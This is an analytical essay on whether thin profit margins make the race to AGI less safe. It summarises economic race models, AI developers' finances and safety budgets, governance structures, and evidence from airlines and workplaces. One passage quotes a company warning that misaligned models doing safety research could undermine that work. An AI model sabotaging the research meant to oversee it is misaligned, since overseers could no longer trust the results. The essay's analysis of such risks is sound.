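*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Shifting resources from safety to speed brings AGI sooner and improves the firm's chance of building it first, but makes a catastrophe more likely.

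In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as it tries to outpace the others. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. This part of the model supports the worry that thinner margins make AI development less safe, if the margins are thinner because new competitors have entered.

The economists find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

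Racing to build AGI can be rational for a firm even when its expected payoff is negative. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that reaches it first without a catastrophe, and every firm loses 100 if any of them causes a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 40%, reaching AGI first is worth 20 on average (60 − 40). If the risk is 60%, it is worth −20 (40 − 60), and all the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that stands aside while a rival wins at that same 60% risk can expect −60, so it would rather be first.

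In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety especially when there are few firms, because developers can then pay for safety as well as capability. This implies that extra resources raise the risk when the number of firms is above the critical size.

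Falling profits have the opposite effects. If every firm becomes poorer, AGI arrives later, regardless of how many firms compete. It is also more dangerous if there are few firms, as people who worry about safety budgets would expect, but less dangerous if there are many, which fits the view of those who welcome thin margins. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

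It is hard to tell which side of the cutoff the real industry is on. The model could explain why some executives warn that AI could be catastrophic and still spend billions building it, since firms above the cutoff would do the same. But an executive who accepts some risk of catastrophe and still expects AGI to do more good than harm would also behave this way.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found a similar split when they varied the price of computing power. In their model, a developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

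p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, and Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute it uses for each. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, while α and β describe how quickly performance and safety improve with more compute. The important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

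If a developer multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by c, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling both kinds of spending improves the odds by 41% if θ is 0.5, but worsens them by 29% if θ is 1.5, because the extra performance then creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. With identical developers, a higher price of compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. The three researchers found this by solving the model at many settings, so it is a regular pattern rather than a theorem.

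They also modelled making compute cheaper for only one developer, which is relevant to the argument that careful companies need healthy profits. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can win while staying safe. A small subsidy can do harm because it gives the developer a lead too small to let it ease off, while its rivals cut corners to keep up.

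The effect of subsidizing a developer depends on how much more careful it is than its competitor. Jensen and colleagues call a developer careful if it believes safety is hard to achieve. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the careful developer is better than subsidizing its competitor if their beliefs about safety are far apart. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes the race more dangerous. On this model, protecting the profits of a company slightly more cautious than its rivals could easily increase the danger.

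### How much delay a racing developer will accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, presents a model with an explicit commercial prize. In the model, N developers go through a takeoff period that begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a constant share, x, of its computing power to research that makes models more capable and a fixed 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

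A larger x shortens the takeoff. It also leaves less time to learn how to make each new model safe before the next one arrives. The model uses these quantities:

- T(x) is the length of the takeoff in months, and τ(x) is the number of months saved by a small increase in x, per unit of increase.
- H(x) is the cumulative hazard when every developer chooses x. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).
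- H′(x) is the hazard added by a small increase in x, again per unit of increase.
- V(x) = H′(x)/τ(x) is the value of a month, meaning the hazard that developers would remove by taking one month longer.

A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them. If they get through safely, each has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. Developers discount the future at a rate of r per month. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of the prize: each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by exp(κ). If p is its probability of winning, its payoff is

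exp(−average H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B)

Now let one developer raise its research share slightly while the others stay where they are. Gan's condition for equilibrium follows in four steps.

1. The developer's own models account for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so total hazard rises by H′/N per unit of extra research.
2. The developer arrives τ months earlier, and each month saved is worth r because the payoff comes sooner.
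3. Its odds of winning improve. Starting from an equal chance of 1/N, a month's head start adds κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N) to its probability of winning. Multiplying by Π and dividing by the expected stake, Π/N + B, gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything that the developers together stand to own.
4. In equilibrium the cost equals the gain, so H′/N = τ[r + κ(N − 1)π/N]. Multiplying both sides by N and dividing by τ gives

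V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Racing developers will slow down only as long as another month of delay removes at least the amount of hazard on the right-hand side. If they all had to follow a single rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, that amount would be just r. The rule would account for all of the hazard, and the prize would no longer matter because one of them would win it at any speed.

Gan's main example has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The hurdle is the sum of Nr (0.75%) and κ(N − 1)π (7.5%), or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The developers put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. If all three took a month longer, the probability would fall to about 73%, but no developer gains by slowing down alone. Under the common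 rule, they would put 0.06% of their compute into capability research and take 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe.

### What happens when the prize shrinks

If π falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the hurdle drops to 4.5% a month. Developers cut their research share from 50% to 8.4%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%. This result is the strongest support in any of these models for the view that lower expected profits slow the race and make it safer.

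But π is the prize's share of the total, so it also depends on B. In the main example, the prize is worth three times as much as an ordinary surviving business. If B stays the same, the prize has to lose two thirds of its value for π to halve. If a price war reduces the value of the prize and the ordinary business by the same proportion, π stays at 0.5 and the race doesn't slow. If it halves the value of the ordinary business but leaves the prize unchanged, π rises to 0.67 and the race speeds up, because a developer that fails to win is left with a less valuable business.

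The table compares these cases and different numbers of rivals. Gan reports the research shares and probabilities for the main example, the smaller prize, and the races with two and four developers. The other three rows follow from the formula.

| Case | Developers | Prize share π | Hurdle, % a month | Compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 3 | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
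| Prize falls by two thirds | 3 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| Prize and ordinary business both halve | 3 | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Ordinary business halves, prize unchanged | 3 | 0.67 | 10.8 | 95% | 81% |
| One developer fewer | 2 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| One developer more | 4 | 0.43 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |
| One developer more, prize falls by 37% | 4 | 0.32 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |

The price cuts of 2026 fell mostly on small models, so they seem to have mainly reduced profits from ordinary business. But strong open models could also reduce what a future winner can charge. The formula depends on what developers expect to be worth at the end of the takeoff, and today's prices are only indirect evidence of that.

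A smaller prize gives developers less reason to hurry, but it could also make them less careful because they have less to protect. This second effect cannot occur in Gan's model, where developers' safety share never changes, but Jensen and colleagues let developers choose how much to spend on safety. If a developer's only loss from a disaster is its chance at the prize, the price of compute and the size of the prize matter only through their ratio, so halving the prize has the same effect as doubling the price of compute. As before, this makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β and more dangerous if it is smaller.

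### What happens when rivals catch up

Adding a developer weakens each one's incentive to hold compute back from capability research, because each takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has one more competitor it could take the prize from. In the model, the takeoff lasts almost 28 months with two developers but under 15 with four, who put all the compute they can into capability research.

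Price wars may shrink the prize and bring in new rivals at the same time. If a fourth developer catches up with the other three, the prize has to fall by about 37% to keep the hurdle where it was, and if it falls by less, the race speeds up.

These results assume that the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of developers, as long as they all choose the same research share. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each new developer adds its own full hazard. The fraction of its own hazard that each developer takes into account then doesn't shrink as the field grows, and the incentive from the prize is strongest with three developers. With more than three, each may spend less on capability research. Total risk still rises with each developer added, from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

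Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion about fragmentation from a different assumption about resources. Their model divides a fixed pool among the firms, whereas in Gan's model each new developer brings its own computing power. Gan's assumption better fits an open-weight developer with its own investors, while a company that relies on customers and staff taken from its rivals is closer to the fixed pool.

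### One developer's restraint and the effect of open publication

A profitable developer could use its profits to slow down by itself, but this achieves little in Gan's main example. If one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring.

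When the prize is smaller, rivals can respond to one developer's slowdown by speeding up. Near the point where all N developers move at the same speed, rivals match a small slowdown only if Π/B, the value of the prize relative to an ordinary business, is greater than N(N − 2). With three developers the threshold is 3, which is also the value in the main example. If the prize is worth less than three ordinary businesses, the rivals speed up instead. The result holds only for small changes, but the same fall in expected profit can slow the race overall and also weaken the influence of a developer that tries to set an example.

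Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. The difference matters for companies that describe their own caution as a way to raise industry standards.

Gan finds that the race would also end if every developer published all its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of the prize. Each developer's research would also advance all the others and add to a danger they all share, so each would take all of the added hazard into account. The hurdle would fall to r, as it would under a common rule.

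Gan names three ways real releases fall short of this. They are delayed, which gives the publisher a head start. Developers keep some research private, so they still have a reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which are not part of the model.

The open-weight models behind the price war also fall short because the leading companies are not the ones releasing them. When Moonshot publishes a model that trails the best closed ones by several months, OpenAI and Anthropic keep their lead and whatever prize comes with it. The release puts pressure on their profits, but they still race each other. This result therefore gives little support to the claim that open-weight competition slows the race. A better argument for that claim would be that the competition shrinks the prize.

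### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the figures as a scenario. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50% research share is an assumption. Gan assumed that π is 0.5, then set κ to the value that makes developers choose the 50% share. The 7.5% in the hurdle is therefore the value needed to explain such a fast race, rather than a measurement. This exercise does not show that real developers would slow down if expected profits fell.

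How much the prize matters also depends on how dangerous the race is. In the main example, where the probability of catastrophe is 75%, removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If developers first count all the hazard they create, removing the contest afterward accounts for only 39% of the gap. When the probability of catastrophe is 25%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%.

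If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, developers would put more than half their compute into capability research even with no prize for speed, because a month of delay reduces the risk too little to be worth the wait. A smaller prize therefore could not bring that share below half. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median risk estimates are 5 to 10%, but the questions were not about a full-speed takeoff, for which a higher estimate would be reasonable.

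The most serious limitation of Gan's model for studying profit margins is that it holds safety effort fixed and leaves out current revenue, so it can't show whether thin margins shrink safety budgets. In the main example, the developers use 45% of their computing power to serve customers, but the revenue doesn't enter their payoff and they need none of it to stay in business.

Gan's model can be used to estimate how much the risk of catastrophe would rise if developers cut the share of compute they spend on safety. In its formula for safety learning, half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Cutting that share from 5% to 1.25% would therefore slow learning by a quarter. Gan tests an equivalent change by making safety research a quarter less productive. Developers then race as fast as they can, and the probability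 of catastrophe rises from 75% to 89%. Shrinking the prize has a larger effect in the opposite direction, lowering the probability to 48.7%.

When developers spend more on safety, they also race faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If all of them had to put 25% of their compute into safety research, they would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limited their speed. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies agreed to safety audits but not to a speed limit.

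A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a single developer whose regulator can move compute to safety from either customers or capability research. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early in the takeoff, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing the date of any capability advance. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services. The model includes this loss but leaves out the developer's lost sales, which are what a company with thin margins would worry about.

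Other models relax some of these assumptions but do not add a safety budget that depends on sales. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can pause and speed up again as safety research catches up, whereas Gan's developers must keep the same research share throughout. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes paying customers but not catastrophes. It finds that competition generally makes companies that build products on a shared AI model spend more on preventing errors.

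## Whether safety budgets come from revenue or from investors

The main models of the AI race leave out any link between a developer's revenue and how much it can spend on safety. Company accounts are a better guide to how strong that link is. Among the leading developers in 2026, Anthropic roughly covered its running costs from sales, while OpenAI spent about twice what it earned and relied on investors for the rest. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams could draw on the profits of much older businesses.

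### Anthropic: costs covered by sales, reserves supplied by investors

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). The figures Rijo takes from the company's filings imply an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. In the third quarter, the company lost $567 million after $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. Without those charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion.

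The business also generates cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic spent only $482 million of it on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left about $3.45 billion. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months has little to do with budgets. Most of it reflects convertible notes, a form of debt that holders can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense.

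Even so, most of the money in the bank came from investors. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, and concluded that Anthropic had spent very little. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) gives the same amount raised, but only $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June. Tully counts $122 billion, including short-term investments. The $131 billion may also include longer-term investments. By any of these figures, Anthropic has spent more than the difference between what it raised and what it holds, because it also spent most of the $21 billion it earned from customers between January 2025 and June 2026.

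Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in late May, about 19 times its free cash flow for the half-year. It could therefore have lost all its profit in 2026 and still had enough money for safety research.

Anthropic's gross margin is harder to determine. In the second quarter, the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing power and infrastructure. If all of that spending had gone to serving customers, 52% of revenue would have remained before other serving costs, such as payments to resellers. The actual share was higher because some of the chips were training models. The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher figure. At an 85% margin, serving customers would have cost about $1.7 billion that quarter, and most of the spending on computing power would have gone to research and training.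 Anthropic would then be close to break-even because it chose to put nearly all of a large gross profit into its next models.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, so revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs of almost $21 billion. At that rate, OpenAI needs about $44 billion a year from investors or lenders.

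OpenAI has no profit from which to pay for safety. It could still fund a large safety program as long as investors are willing to cover its losses. But every department competes for the same money, and investors who are paying for growth have little reason to favor the safety team.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies that make most of their money from advertising. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a net profit of $100 billion for 2024, and Meta reported $62 billion. Neither company needs to fund safety work by selling tokens, and a price war over AI models would have to become far more severe before it threatened either company's survival. Both spend heavily on data centers, however, so not all of that profit is available for safety work. Funding for their safety researchers depends on what each company's managers consider worthwhile.

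High profits do not guarantee spending on safety. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks, which employees had previously done. Those reviews covered app features more than frontier models, but Meta could easily have afforded to keep the reviewers.

### What is known about safety budgets

None of these four developers appears to publish the total it spends on safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's single sum for computing power and infrastructure went to safety research. Even if the companies did publish totals, comparing them would be difficult, because the same work can count as safety or as ordinary product development. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

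The few available staffing figures are old and cover only particular teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The Google DeepMind team doing similar work reported the same month that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. DeepMind's owner was profitable and OpenAI was not, which fits the idea that surplus profit pays for safety. But several researchers who left OpenAI said they had lost confidence in its leadership, which more profit would not have fixed.

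Outside estimates are no more precise. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. Publications are a poor guide to spending because companies keep much of their work private.

A developer in financial trouble during a price war would save very little by dismissing its safety staff. Employing 1,000 safety staff at an average of $1 million each, both probably overestimates, would cost $1 billion a year. That is about 1.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which is about $68 billion at its third-quarter pace. Dismissing a team of that size would reduce OpenAI's annual loss by only about 2%. However, managers who order cuts across every department may not exempt the safety team.

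Computing power costs much more. If Anthropic had rented enough chips to increase its second-quarter computing power by a fifth, and used them all for safety research, it would have spent another $1.1 billion, more than its operating profit for the quarter.

Spending on safety research may also be shifting from salaries to chips. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A developer can expand this research quickly without hiring anyone, as long as it can spare the chips. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that misaligned models could undermine the work, so people would still have to check it.

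The need for such work may grow just as margins shrink. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. According to Rijo, the company warns in the November version of the prospectus that it may soon reach the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, which would trigger additional safety rules.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

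On July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, to working out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It announced a new team for this work, called Superalignment, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research.

OpenAI did not appear to be short of money. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment that January, and OpenAI's valuation rose steeply over the following year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". A few days later *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it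 had never received the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

That summer, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI remained committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Unlike the earlier promise, this one did not reserve computing resources for a single team or research problem, and outsiders could not check it without knowing which projects OpenAI counted as safety.

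The original wording was also weaker than it sounded, because it referred only to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two. By the third year, in 2026, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while spending only 0.7% of its computing power on the problem.

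The episode is strong evidence against the idea that ample capital ensures safety spending. It is weaker evidence about margins, since OpenAI was losing money at the time and a profitable company might have been more generous. Higher margins would have given OpenAI more money but also a stronger reason to turn the team down, because chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024 and each chip lent to safety researchers would have meant giving up more profit from customers.

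### How lower margins can reduce investors' money

Investors have already paid for some of Anthropic's caution. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to permit every lawful use of them, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was losing money in the quarter when it took this position, and three months later investors gave it another $65 billion.

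Investors funded AI developers because they expected to make money eventually. If a price war convinces them that AI will never be very profitable, a developer that depends on their money will find it harder to raise more, even if its own sales hold up.

Suppose investors expect a company to reach annual revenue of 100 and value it at 25 times its expected profit. The company wants to raise 50, and that valuation includes the new money.

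| Expected profit margin | Expected profit | Value of the company | Share it must sell to raise 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 500 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 250 | 20% |
| 5% | 5 | 125 | 40% |
| 2% | 2 | 50 | 100% |

To raise money, a company must sell investors a share of itself equal to K / (M × R × m), where K is the amount it wants to raise, M is the multiple of profit that investors pay, R is expected revenue and m is the expected margin. Halving the margin from 20% to 10% doubles that share, which the existing owners can still accept. As the margin approaches 2%, they would have to sell nearly the entire company, so outside funding stops well before profits reach zero.

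The margin in this formula is the one investors expect years from now, and a bad quarter may hardly change it. Anthropic could still raise capital after a modest fall in its margin. It reported on November 2 that its adjusted operating margin had fallen by four percentage points. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, still proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Two days later, the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83, raising about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

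Some investors also have reasons to keep funding a developer when its margins are thin. Blake points out that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and offer its models to their cloud customers. They may accept a poor return on their shares if Anthropic spends the money on their chips. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the company does not disclose how much it pays each partner or earns through each. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Anthropic's margin depends on terms that these partners could change.

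Other investors may care mainly about the prize for winning the race, and could keep funding a developer through years of low margins. But they are betting on speed, so they would probably object more to a long delay than to a small loss. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A developer that raises capital on that basis could afford a lot of safety research but have little time to use the results.

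A lower valuation can also hurt a company before it needs new funding. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, so when the share price falls they have to give more shares or more cash to keep the same people, including safety researchers with offers from rivals.

### What a stock-market listing and founder control change

Shareholders who want higher profits can normally vote for directors who will cut costs, but Anthropic's shareholders have little power to do this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any right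 to profits.

Buyers of ordinary shares therefore cannot force Anthropic to close a safety team, and no rival can take it over against the founders' wishes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, notes that the arrangement also lets the company opt out of some of the stock exchange's rules on independent directors. Few others can hold the people in charge to account, whether they want to raise safety spending or cut it.

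Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust. If enough of them leave, the trust takes over, and he sees its purpose as good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The protection therefore depends on what a few people believe. It also does not stop investors from selling, and a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money and keep staff.

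Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows them to give up profit for safety but does not set a minimum safety budget.

Listing makes the duty somewhat easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to sue over the balancing requirement. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so the threshold is $2 million instead of about $35 billion. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. People who own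 no shares cannot sue on this ground.

OpenAI's business also became a public benefit corporation, in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit foundation. Delaware's attorney general agreed to the change on the condition that directors consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. But it applies only to decisions that directors recognize as about safety, and they may not see approving a tight budget for the whole company as one.

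A large reserve gives a company another reason to be cautious, because it has something to lose. Nolan reports a warning in the prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would then have to claim against the developer itself. A company with $200 billion in the bank could lose all of it in court, so it has more reason to prevent such an incident than a company close to bankruptcy, which has little left to lose.

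### Which developers are exposed, and how soon

OpenAI is the most exposed of the four because it needs new money soonest. If price cuts reduced its revenue by a fifth and its costs stayed the same, its annual loss would rise from about $44 billion to $52 billion, just as investors were becoming less confident about future margins. The pressure would come with its next large funding round, or possibly sooner if managers started saving in advance.

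Anthropic has more time, though its contracts for computing power limit how much. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of the company's obligations fall due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. Other costs ran at about $20 billion a year in the second quarter, some of them paid in shares. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would fall about $22 billion short over those 12 months. It has roughly $200 billion to draw on, including money from its stock-market listing.

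The gap would then widen. Anthropic expects nearly half of its $895 billion in commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, which works out to about $116 billion a year from October 2027. If sales did not grow, it would use up about $68 billion of its reserve each year, and the reserve would run out in the first half of 2030. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the reserve would last until early 2029. These dates assume that Anthropic raises no more money and cancels no commitments. In practice, it could get out of some contracts, and its directors would certainly start cutting spending before the money ran out.

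Williams thinks Anthropic could easily pay for its commitments if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle to do so if demand for its products is close to saturation.

A shortfall would affect salaries and computing power differently. By Tully's count, Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, by value, of the seven large infrastructure contracts in the October prospectus. If it had to save money quickly, it would look first at costs it could still avoid, including staff. But if the shortfall came from weak demand, the company would also have chips it had already paid for that customers were not using. Lending them to safety researchers would cost almost nothing extra, unless managers wanted them for training the next model.

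Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are the least threatened by cheap AI models. A fall in advertising revenue would harm them more, as would their parent companies deciding that the AI business no longer justified its cost. Either could happen within a single budget year, long before the parent company was in financial difficulty.

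## What happened to safety in other industries when profits fell

The AI price war is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on safety, but economists have studied similar questions in other industries for decades. Airlines and workplaces generally became somewhat less safe when money was short. Nuclear power plants did not become less safe when their owners had to compete on price, though they were earning high profits at the time. The evidence on banks is mixed.

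### Airlines

Airline accidents are hard to conceal, so researchers can compare them with airlines' profits. Golbe's *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) examined 11 large US airlines in 1963–66 and 1967–70. The more profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In *Fear of Flying?* (1991), a review of this research, Rose points out that accidents are too rare for such a small study to detect much.

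Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The study related each airline's accidents in one year to its operating margin the year before, so that the cost of a crash could not distort the result. In simplified form, the model was

expected accidents = D × exp(β × margin + other factors)

where D is the number of departures, and the other factors include average flight length, the airline's experience and conditions across the industry that year. Rose estimated β at about −0.97. If an airline's margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, a typical variation in the sample, it could expect about 7% fewer accidents the following year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

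This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it unlikely that the effect arose because some airlines had managers who were better at both making money and preventing accidents.

The link was strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. Reports of incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident, followed the same pattern between 1981 and 1986. When margins rose by one percentage point, small airlines reported 4 to 8% fewer incidents and medium-sized ones 2 to 3% fewer, while the largest reported about 1% more. But airlines have some discretion over which incidents they report, and a careful airline may report more of them.

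Rose offers several explanations for the difference. Large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or regulators may watch them more closely and leave them less room to cut safety spending.

Later studies mostly support a link between money and safety, but they disagree about its form. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) used monthly data for the whole US industry from 1990 to 2014. A 10% rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8 to 9% more accidents and serious incidents. Airlines also broke more workplace safety rules when fuel prices rose, which suggests that managers were cutting corners. Stamolampros found less evidence that unhappy staff were making more mistakes. The accident result is fragile, because it disappears if the delay is set to one or two months.

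Peter Madsen, a management researcher, studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. He found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. This suggests that accidents are most likely when a company is just above or below a profit target, where a small saving decides whether managers meet it. A newly listed AI developer that is about to miss its forecast may be under more pressure to cut corners than one with a large loss that everyone expected. Another study, *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA*, found that profitability on its own did not predict accidents.

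All these effects are small compared with the general improvement in air safety. The US government let airlines compete freely on price from 1978, and Rose's review reports that the accident rate was 54% lower in the decade after that than in the decade before. The rate had already been falling at a similar pace. Price competition also brought in new airlines. Between 1979 and 1986, their passengers were much more likely to die in a crash than passengers on established airlines. But only three of the 19 new airlines had any fatal accidents, and studies that counted all accidents found the new airlines no worse than established ones.

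### Workplaces

Companies can also cut spending on their own staff's safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched government injury records from about 25,000 US workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical variation, the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6% higher the next year. This effect is larger than earlier researchers had estimated for safety inspections that end in a fine.

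Debt could be a sign of some other problem, such as poor management, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that raised or lowered some companies' cash for reasons that had little to do with safety. They compared each affected workplace with a similar unaffected one. To put the results on one scale, they estimated the effect of a change in annual cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets.

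| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect on injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those with profits abroad, which they could bring home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35% | 8.7% lower with more cash |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with large debts to repay in 2008 | 11.9% higher with less cash |
| Changes in oil prices, 2002–09 | Oil producers, at their workplaces outside the oil business | 8.4% lower with more cash |

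Each of these tests has weaknesses. Injuries at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the credit crisis. The oil test covers only 19 producers. And when Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time without using any of these events, they found no relation between cash flow and injuries. The best argument for their conclusion is that the tests of three largely unrelated events all found effects in the same direction. In the tax and oil tests, the effect was stronger at companies with more debt.

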